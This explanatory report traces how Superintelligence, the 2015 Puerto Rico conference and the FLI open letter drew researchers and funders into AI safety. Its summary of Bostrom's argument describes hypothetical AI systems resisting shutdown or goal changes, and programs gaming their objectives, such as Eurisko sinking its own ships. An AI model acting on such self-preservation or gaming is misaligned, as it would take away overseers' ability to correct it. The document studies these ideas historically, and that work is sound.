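# How Superintelligence and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference brought researchers and funders into AI safety

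## AI safety before the summer of 2014

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than people. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its designers intend. Until the mid-2010s, almost nobody worked on AI safety for a living. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit less than a year old, brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI followed, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. In this report, "the 2014–15 events" means the book, the conference, the letter and the grants.

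The field of AI safety has since grown many times over, and the reason is not obvious. The events of 2014–15 were field-building, which is work meant to raise the number of people and institutions in a field rather than to solve its problems directly. Their counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. This is hard to estimate because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, may also have caused the growth. Deep learning is behind most AI progress since 2012, and the sudden improvement in AI systems might have alarmed researchers and funders even without the book or the conference. If so, some of the alarm should predate July 2014, and some of it does.

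### People and money

Three organisations did most of the dedicated work on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematics of making smarter-than-human systems safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, studied large questions about the future of civilisation, including AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats that could cause human extinction, had barely started work.

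The best figures on their budgets come from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that gave rise to Open Philanthropy, later the field's largest philanthropic funder. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), FHI had about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) for 2013, and MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014. GiveWell had no figure for CSER. The two known sums come to a little over $2 million a year, which overstates AI safety funding before the book because FHI also studied other risks and half of MIRI's 2014 fell after publication. MIRI had raised slightly more in 2013, but only because of a single donation of about $525,000. Excluding that gift, its income rose from 2013 to 2014, though yearly totals cannot show whether the rise began before July.

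Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in its July 2015 post *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment when *Superintelligence* came out. Soares had a reason to stress how small the field had been, since MIRI was opening a fundraiser the next day. His count also leaves out part-timers, philosophers whose subject was wider, and computer scientists who worked on neighbouring problems, such as proving that a program behaves as specified, without calling the work alignment. Still, the order of magnitude is believable, because MIRI's own research team numbered only three in mid-2015, even after a hire in March.

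### The profession's first look, in 2009

AI researchers had already examined the question once and were mostly reassured. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. The 25 members listed by AAAI included prominent researchers such as Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to review and respond to concerns about humans losing control of "computer-based intelligences".

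Nineteen of them met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21–22 February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA. But they noted that the biologists had faced fast-moving developments and a recent moratorium on research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace" (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

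The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. It suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and it wanted attention to return to shorter-term challenges such as privacy, legal liability and criminals' use of AI. Still, members felt that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it.

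Little came of the panel's work at first. Six panellists presented the highlights in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2009). Three years later, Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished their text in an academic volume, still as an interim report. The panel did have one institutional successor, Stanford's long-running One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose origins Horvitz (2014) traces to it. Concern about the long term therefore also developed inside the profession independently of Bostrom's book, although it was much calmer than Bostrom's.

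Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, remembered the panel less favorably. By his account in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), its primary conclusion was that such technology was too far off to be a present concern. The interim report is more hedged, but Selman's recollection broadly supports Russell's account. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on FLI's website from about five years after the panel, Selman describes a general feeling that developments needed careful study but without much urgency. The panel found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist.

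Russell had met the same indifference in the late 1990s, when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in the field did not care to discuss long-term impacts. His conversation with GiveWell contains a fairly full diagnosis:

- Harm from advanced machines was a theme of science fiction and of a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials.
- Researchers sometimes heard talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field.
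- Time spent on abstract long-term risks was time taken from projects that mattered now.
- The international AI community was fragmented, with no body to set guidelines.
- There was no technical framework in which to do the work, which Russell considered the key obstacle.

Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, adds a historical reason. AI researchers had twice promised too much and lost funding and reputation as a result, in the slumps known as AI winters. Researchers who lived with that legacy learned to avoid anything that seemed like hype.

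These obstacles call for different remedies. Better AI systems weaken the science-fiction objection, but they also make ordinary AI research more rewarding and therefore harder to leave. A serious book or a meeting of eminent people might do more to supply the missing respectability and research framework.

### Deep learning starts to work

Three years after the Asilomar meeting, the pace of AI progress stopped being disappointing. ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its organisers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 classes. The usual score is the top-5 error rate, the share of images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. In 2010 and 2011, nobody entered a deep learning model and the best error rate was 25.8%, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

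In the autumn of 2012, a team from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with the network now known as AlexNet, the only deep learning entry that year. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained it on graphics processors to make the computation fast enough. AlexNet's error rate was 16.42%, against 26.17% for the runner-up, according to results reprinted in *Deep Image* (2015). That gap of nearly ten points was large for a contest in which the leading conventional entries were within a point of one another.

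Other teams switched to deep convolutional networks almost at once. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used these networks. The best error rate in the 2014 contest was 6.66%, compared with about 5.1% for a human. Few had expected this. Conitzer recalls that most AI researchers had dismissed the line of work that led to it, which is some reason to have taken less comfort from the 2009 panel's sense of the pace of AI progress.

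DeepMind, a London start-up, then applied the method to choosing actions rather than labelling images. In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a system that played Atari video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The network took in the last four frames of the game as raw pixels and estimated, for each possible joystick action, the total future reward if the player took that action now. After each move, training adjusted the estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for the best action a′ in the next situation s′, and γ is a factor below one that makes distant rewards count for less.

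Successive frames of a game closely resemble each other, which disrupts this kind of training, so the team stored past moves in a memory and trained on random samples from it. They used one architecture for seven games and gave it no game-specific information. The system beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

The system played only seven old video games, but its design was close to the one the safety arguments were about, a general learner that pursues whatever its reward signal measures. Two months later, in the GiveWell conversation, Russell raised the difficulty that somebody must define the condition that triggers the reward. He thought Bostrom's example of an AI that ruins the world by maximising paperclips applied to reinforcement learning as much as to goals written by hand.

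Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014. An AFP report the next day, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), gives press estimates of $400 million to $500 million. The price was around two hundred times the combined annual budget of MIRI and FHI. Writing in *Fortune*, Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, treated the purchase as a commercial matter, a way to predict what customers want and to fend off rivals.

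The deal also included plans for an AI ethics board, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Concern about where the technology might lead was therefore part of a very large business deal six months before *Superintelligence* was published. It is unclear how much the board did. The Guardian later asked repeatedly who sat on it and what it discussed, but DeepMind would not say. In January 2016 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said only that the company had convened the board and that its business was confidential.

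In his slides, Selman links these developments to his colleagues' change of mood. He writes that by about 2014 a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently from the 2009 panel, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than fifty years. He also lists deep learning, larger engineering teams and commercial interest on a scale new to the field. This is one man's reading, but he had co-chaired the 2009 panel and was well placed to compare. His account is probably the best single piece of testimony that deep learning was shifting opinion on its own. But it doesn't show that researchers were changing jobs as a result, and Selman notes that they had no consensus on what to do.

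### Russell, Hawking and the founding of FLI

Russell was the most prominent AI researcher to speak up before the book. On 9 August 2013 (Future of Humanity Institute, 2013), he chaired a panel in Beijing at the same international conference where the AAAI findings had been presented four years earlier. He asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. In slides titled *The Future of AI*, Russell (2013) wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history and "perhaps the last event in human history". He also asserted that progress was accelerating and that an industrial and military race was under way.

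Bryson (2013), who was on the panel, described it in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. The panellists had feared a poor turnout because it was a Friday afternoon and no contributed talks followed, but the hall was full, more so than for many of the plenary lectures. The discussion was "intense but cordial", and part of it was about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. She recalled that Russell wanted AI researchers to organise as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Thrun, who had also sat on the 2009 panel, was extremely optimistic. The full hall shows that attendees were already curious about the subject eleven months before *Superintelligence* was published, though it is weaker evidence of agreement.

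The following February, Russell told GiveWell that the case for putting off work on AI risk had weakened over the previous five to ten years because progress had sped up in many parts of AI. He proposed a retreat of one or two weeks where about a dozen researchers would work out a technical framework. This was almost a year before the Puerto Rico conference, which was much larger. Russell expected publication and useful first results to take a few more years, and he thought that only then would there be a realistic chance of money from government science funders such as DARPA or the National Science Foundation.

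FLI was founded the next month, in March 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, which names five founders: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran it. In April, Tegmark and Russell published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can. Hawking's fame could bring that argument to readers whom a conference panel in Beijing would never reach. On 24 May, FLI held its launch event at MIT, with Wilczek and Tallinn among the speakers.

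Tegmark helped found FLI and Wilczek spoke at its launch, so the article and the institute are better counted as one development than as two independent signs of rising concern. Some of this activity was also connected to Bostrom. Anders Sandberg of FHI, Bostrom's institute, sat on the Beijing panel, and in February 2014 Russell cited Bostrom's paperclip argument and recommended that GiveWell talk to Bostrom. Bostrom's ideas had circulated for years before he put them in a book. The publication of *Superintelligence* in July 2014 cannot have caused these earlier developments, but the people and arguments behind the book may well have caused some of them.

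## What Superintelligence argued and whom it reached

Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, when his readers were mostly transhumanists, people who hope technology will radically extend human lives and abilities. *Superintelligence* grew out of a wider project on threats to human survival. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile in *The New Yorker*, reports that Bostrom came to find the chapters on biotechnology and nanotechnology less compelling while the AI chapter kept growing, until he moved it into its own file.

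### The argument

Bostrom starts from the claim that machines may surpass people in virtually every field. He considers several routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement of humans and computer emulation of whole brains, and finds AI the most plausible. Engineers can copy a digital mind, edit it and give it more memory and faster processors, which nobody can do with a brain. He gives no firm date, but in a poll he ran among AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

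The change might also come quickly. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio, as Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in a review for the journal *Futures*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further). If human engineers supply a constant effort and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence rises linearly. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence I, then dI/dt = kI/R, and growth is exponential when the difficulty R is constant. If R also rises in proportion to I, growth is linear again. The case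 for an "intelligence explosion" therefore depends heavily on how fast the difficulty rises, which in 2014 was a matter of judgement. Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thinks a fast or moderate one is likely enough to take seriously, and that the leading project might then get far enough ahead to achieve its goals, whatever they were, on a global scale.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at reaching goals, so greater intelligence does not by itself give an agent better goals. Brundage illustrates the thesis with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

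A harmless-looking goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share several intermediate ones: staying in operation, keeping their final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to count blades of grass has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't count once it is shut down, so it could get in people's way without being hostile to them.

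A superintelligence would also, by default, do what its designers asked for rather than what they meant. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Real programs had already done this kind of thing on a much smaller scale. Eurisko, a 1981 program, learned a naval war game and won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It won again the following year by sinking its own damaged ships.

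The control problem, as Bostrom calls it, is how to get a superintelligent machine to do what people want. Its makers could not count on correcting their mistakes afterwards, because the machine would have reasons to resist being shut down or having its goals changed. They would therefore need a solution before they built the machine, and Bostrom worries that finding one will take longer than building the AI. He opens the book with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl egg, so that they can raise an owl to protect them, and put off the question of how to tame it. Most of the obvious remedies are less safe than they look. For example, an "oracle" that only answers questions might contain processes that act on the world in order to find an answer.

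In the last chapters, Bostrom argues that society should slow down dangerous technologies, speed up protective ones, and develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found these principles hard to disagree with, but thought Bostrom said too little about which technologies to speed up or how to make competing companies cooperate.

### Old ideas and new ones

Much of this was not new. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, with the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" contained the core of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom uses a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, to suggest that machines could pass through the human range quickly: the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between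 Einstein and a superintelligence. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom did not intend the book to be deeply original, and that his contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academia.

Brundage also found the book rigorous, but he rated what it achieved more highly. He thought it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on long-term AI risk, which was mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalists' books. The chapters on control impressed him most, because Bostrom shows the flaws in one promising solution after another. He saw less progress in the chapters on society, because people had long been calling for values to guide the design of technology.

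A clear synthesis could still matter a great deal because, as Russell had told GiveWell, the field lacked credentials and a technical framework. Bostrom similarly told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the field and that academics did not want to look like them. A book by an Oxford professor, published by Oxford University Press, helped with credibility. It did less to supply a technical framework because, as Brundage points out, Bostrom did not develop any of his better solutions in enough detail for anyone to implement them soon.

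### Musk, Gates and Altman

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. On 3 August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that "we need to be super careful with AI" and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces this post and a second one, in which he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 4 August ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) brought the story to a general audience and linked his warning to his reading of Bostrom.

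Musk was already worried before *Superintelligence* came out. On 17 June he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on" and not to make money. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January. Weiss (2014) reports in *Elon Musk* that he also spoke of a *Terminator*-like future. Bostrom was not his only source. That October, The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that Musk had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the same danger. Musk did not claim in his posts that Bostrom had changed his mind. More plausibly, the book sharpened a worry he already had and gave him something to point other people to.

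Bostrom toured the United States from 3 to 12 September. The Future of Humanity Institute's programme lists him at Microsoft Research on the 9th, Google's headquarters on the 11th and MIRI on the 12th. FLI co-hosted him at Harvard on the 4th, four months before the Puerto Rico conference. The book was therefore reaching technology companies and the conference's future organisers within weeks of publication.

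It is less clear whether he also spoke at DeepMind that month. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of the influence of the book and of later FHI research, lists a talk there on 22 September 2014. The tour programme includes no DeepMind event, and the video of Bostrom's Google talk appeared online on the same date, according to the notice copied in the blog post *Nick Bostrom* (2014). The university may have confused the Google talk with one at DeepMind. But the programme does include a London event on 23 September without a named host, and DeepMind was a London company.

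On 2 October the BBC's *Newsnight* invited Bostrom and Bryson, the computer scientist from the Beijing panel, to discuss whether AI was a problem or a solution. In Bryson's transcript, *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)*, the presenter asks whether people should be "excited or terrified or maybe both". The programme showed a film about DeepMind's Atari-playing system before the discussion, so a viewer who came away worried could have been reacting to that system or to Bostrom. Musk's warnings did not persuade everyone in Silicon Valley. Metz (2018) recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, thought Musk was being alarmist and invited him to dinner on 19 November.

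On 28 January 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, Bill Gates wrote in answer to questions on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be positive, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Musk's concerns back to Bostrom, but Gates did not mention *Superintelligence* in that answer. A week earlier, he had told the magazine *Backchannel* that he did not want to "stop things or slow things down", according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

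Gates did bring up the book that March, in a discussion with Musk at the Boao Forum in China (Liu, 29 March 2015, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* reports that he would "highly recommend" it and that he agreed with Musk about how serious the risk was. He also called FLI's new research programme "absolutely fantastic", which delighted Tegmark (2015, *Gates & Musk discuss AI*). In June 2016 he recommended the book again, along with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* (Quartz, *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*). Gates does not explain in any of these statements when he became concerned or what convinced him. The person he named in January was Musk, so Bostrom's argument may have reached him partly second-hand.

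Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and later a co-founder of OpenAI, published *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) in February. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Part of his reasoning closely followed the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that a machine need not be evil to be a threat, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and self-preservation would help with many of them. He also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he learned that programs often achieve their objective in ways nobody predicted. Like Musk and Gates, he praised the book but did not say it had changed his mind.

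### What AI researchers made of it

The people who built AI received the book much less warmly. Khatchadourian observed that those who considered AI no problem tended to work in the field. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, compared worrying about AI to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier of Microsoft thought the debate was really about religion.

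Others dismissed the book as philosophy, but that is not an objection to any of its premises. Brundage thought Bostrom's training in philosophy helped him test proposals for controlling AI. Russell defended the book by saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Russell was harder than Bostrom to dismiss as an outsider, but some machine learning researchers still did so, treating him as a representative of an older kind of AI.

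The most common substantive objection was about timing. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, found it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Etzioni conceded that the field must one day face profound philosophical questions, and he had written a short paper on them decades earlier, but he had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. Brundage replied to such critics that Bostrom's argument did not depend on AI being close, because keeping it safe could be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. That is a good reply to Feigenbaum but only a partial one to Etzioni, because early research might be useless if nobody knows what the eventual systems will look like.

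Russell replied that nobody should rely on the timing. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and a day later Leo Szilard read the remark and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that experts can be badly wrong, in either direction. A closer example soon came from AI. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions for photographs. Poggio responded that the network merely associated words with objects and did not understand what it saw.

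The more technical critics disputed the idea of a rapid takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks with many separate mental modules. He thought there was no single place to improve it, and so no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace doubted that the crossover point would matter so much, because she found surprisingly little evidence that funding, a stand-in for effort, strongly affects a technology's rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit AI, which in Bostrom's ratio would mean steeply rising recalcitrance. He thought human intelligence might face the same limit, which could explain why whales and elephants have larger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

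Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon told Khatchadourian that human-level AI is very far off if the brain is a million separate evolved tricks, but that the brain might instead rest on some twenty-three general mechanisms. Deep learning had made computer vision fairly good without a million tricks, which counts somewhat against Hanson's point but could not settle it. Bengio himself said that nobody could make more than informed guesses.

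Hanson, Grace and Bengio did not dispute Bostrom's theses about goals. Their objections matter most for his conclusion that people must solve the control problem in advance. If AI improved gradually and in many places at once, researchers could find failures in weaker systems and fix them before stronger ones arrived. Brundage responded that Bostrom's analysis would still help people design less powerful systems, which is a reason to do the research but gives less reason to do it urgently.

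People who agreed with Bostrom did not necessarily go on to work on the problem. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, told him that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Hinton feared that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He also thought that less intelligent things had no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

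The book may even have put some people off. Khatchadourian thought it had helped create a polarised atmosphere that made it hard for researchers to take a middle position in public, while more of them were starting to suspect that the long-term questions deserved work.

### Oxford's claims for the book

Oxford itself has made the strongest claims for the book's influence. Britain periodically grades research at its universities, and the results help decide how much public money each one receives. For the 2021 round, universities also submitted case studies of how their research had affected the world outside academia. Oxford submitted one, under philosophy, on *Superintelligence* and later work at FHI. Because Oxford wrote the case study to win credit, it had good reason to claim as much influence as it could support and no reason to ask what would have happened without the book.

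In a case study, the University of Oxford reports that *Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies worldwide and was translated into 31 languages. The sales figure may well be right, since Oxford University Press is a department of the university, but outsiders cannot check it from the case study, which lists no sales record as evidence. The figure also covers all sales up to 2020, not just those in the six months before the Puerto Rico conference. The best independent sign that the book was widely read in those months is Khatchadourian's statement that it became a *New York Times* best-seller in 2014.

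Oxford's claim that *Superintelligence* "has reached over 7,000,000 people" is weaker. Bostrom's TED talk had over 4.8 million views on TED's site and over 2.2 million on YouTube, which add up to the same figure. View counts can include the same person more than once, and they don't measure how many people read the book.

Other claims have better outside support. Press reports confirm the endorsements by Musk and Gates, although the case study's quotation from Musk omits his comparison with nuclear weapons. Brundage's review supports Oxford's statement that rigorous work on the subject had been scarce. He wrote the review at Arizona State University, though he was sympathetic enough to join FHI a year after it appeared. Oxford also quotes members of the public, including one who wanted to change fields and work on the control problem after reading the book. These comments show that the book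 moved some readers, but Oxford chose which ones to quote and does not report whether anyone changed fields.

The section on government policy has less to do with the book. After Bostrom and FHI gave evidence, a House of Lords committee recommended that researchers applying for funding show they are aware of how others might misuse their work. It also recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI and machine learning, the field Bostrom was warning about.

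For the growth of AI safety, the most important claim in Oxford's summary is that the research led to "the introduction of AI safety as a focus area for philanthropic funding". Its main evidence is that Open Philanthropy had committed $114,813,767 to work on risks from advanced AI since 2015. Open Philanthropy recommended *Superintelligence* in a 2015 report on those risks, and a year later Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, wrote that the book was one of the things that had changed his mind. Both documents are public and several years older than the case study, so they are much better evidence that the book influenced a major funder than the private email from a programme officer that Oxford also cites. But "introduction" overstates the book's role, because donors were already funding MIRI and GiveWell was already looking into AI risk before it came out.

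## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

FLI was already planning its first conference when *Superintelligence* came out. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that the institute planned the meeting at least six months ahead. The conference opened on 2 January 2015, so planning began by the first days of July 2014. It was therefore not a response to the book's sales or to Musk's posts about the book that August, although some of the organisers already knew Bostrom's arguments.

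The meeting, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from Friday evening to Monday lunchtime at a hotel in San Juan. According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, FLI and CSER organised it with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both. Popular Science puts attendance at roughly 70, while FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), puts it at about 80.

### The guest list

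The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Their technical credentials made it hard for researchers to dismiss the committee as a fringe. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, Russell and Peter Norvig of Google had written the standard AI textbook, and Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI. DeepMind's three founders were also members. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee.

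Bostrom and five colleagues from FHI attended as guests, as did five people from MIRI. Together they must have been a large share of the people then working on AI safety. At least eleven guests worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the three inventors of AlexNet. Economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors and several doctoral students also attended. Howie Lempel came from GiveWell, where he was working on Open Philanthropy's investigation of global catastrophic risks.

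Some guests were known doubters. Robin Hanson, who rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff, sat on the economics panel. Tomaso Poggio, who had just underestimated how soon a program would caption photographs, also attended. But several of the most important people in deep learning were missing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng are not on the attendee list or in FLI's group photograph.

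### Five sessions and no reporters

The programme had five sessions of about three hours each. Most consisted of a few short talks followed by a panel. On Saturday morning, four speakers gave overviews: Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. The afternoon was about jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning, Hassabis, Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious and Tom Mitchell discussed the prospects for human-level AI. The organisers asked participants to hold questions about ethics or machines' goals until four o'clock.

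The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began at four, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge joined the panel. In the *Wired* article *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk was speaking on a subject long left to "obscure academics". A banquet by the beach followed the session. On Monday morning, participants discussed law and ethics, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone.

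Only one session in five was about the subject that most divided the guests, and it came after a day and a half on less divisive subjects. Selman, whose 2009 panel had been sceptical of the idea, spoke in the same session as Bostrom. The programme left two hours after lunch on both full days for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

The conference organizers seem to have sought agreement on action among people who disagreed about forecasts. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". Two researchers who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 1% and 50% respectively will not settle their disagreement in a weekend, but they might agree on a list of research problems.

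FLI kept reporters out and applied its version of the Chatham House Rule, under which nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. It had not told the press about the meeting, and Popular Science could not get a complete list of attendees even afterwards. FLI said it wanted to encourage candour, which is believable in a field where a remark about superintelligence could end up under a picture of the Terminator. Secrecy made it easier for a sceptic to concede a point, or for a worried researcher to admit it.

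The agreement in San Juan is very weak evidence of what share of AI researchers were worried. FLI picked the guests, and people who give up the first weekend of January to discuss the future of AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. After three days of eating and talking with their hosts, they would have found it awkward to refuse to sign something. There is also no public record of what the doubters said. The agreement is much better evidence that some of the most respected people in the field were willing to be publicly associated with the subject, which is roughly what AI safety had lacked.

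Like the Puerto Rico conference, the 2009 panel gathered invited experts, but it mostly concluded that the public needed reassurance. Selman, Mitchell and Tom Dietterich took part in both. Either such people had changed their minds by 2015 or the organisers had asked them a different question, and the text that came out of the conference suggests that the question explains much of the difference.

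### What the letter asked for

The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. It opens with the successes of AI in areas such as speech recognition and image classification. It then argues that as these techniques leave the laboratory, even small improvements become worth large sums of money, which brings in more investment and research. According to the letter, the possible benefits are huge, and "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable", so it is worth studying how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

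AI research had mostly produced techniques that were neutral about purpose. In the letter's third paragraph, the signatories recommended more work on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They described this as a significant expansion of the field, which is probably the letter's most ambitious claim, since it would make safety part of AI research and not a topic for outside critics. They traced this work back to the 2009 panel but did not mention how sceptical the panel had been.

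The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk". A member of the 2009 panel could have signed it without changing their views, because the panel had already favoured this kind of research.

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote the first drafts of the open letter and the more detailed research priorities document, according to FHI. An FHI researcher's note on the institute's website records that the letter circulated at the conference, so the guests were responding to a draft, though FHI adds that the final texts reflect many of the views they expressed. Calo was one of several researchers who gave substantial input, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015).

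Russell, Tegmark and Dewey included economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. They divided the computer science into four problems:

- **Verification** is showing that a system meets its specification, ideally with a mathematical proof.
- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted.
- **Security** is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
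- **Control** is keeping people able to correct or stop the system once it is running.

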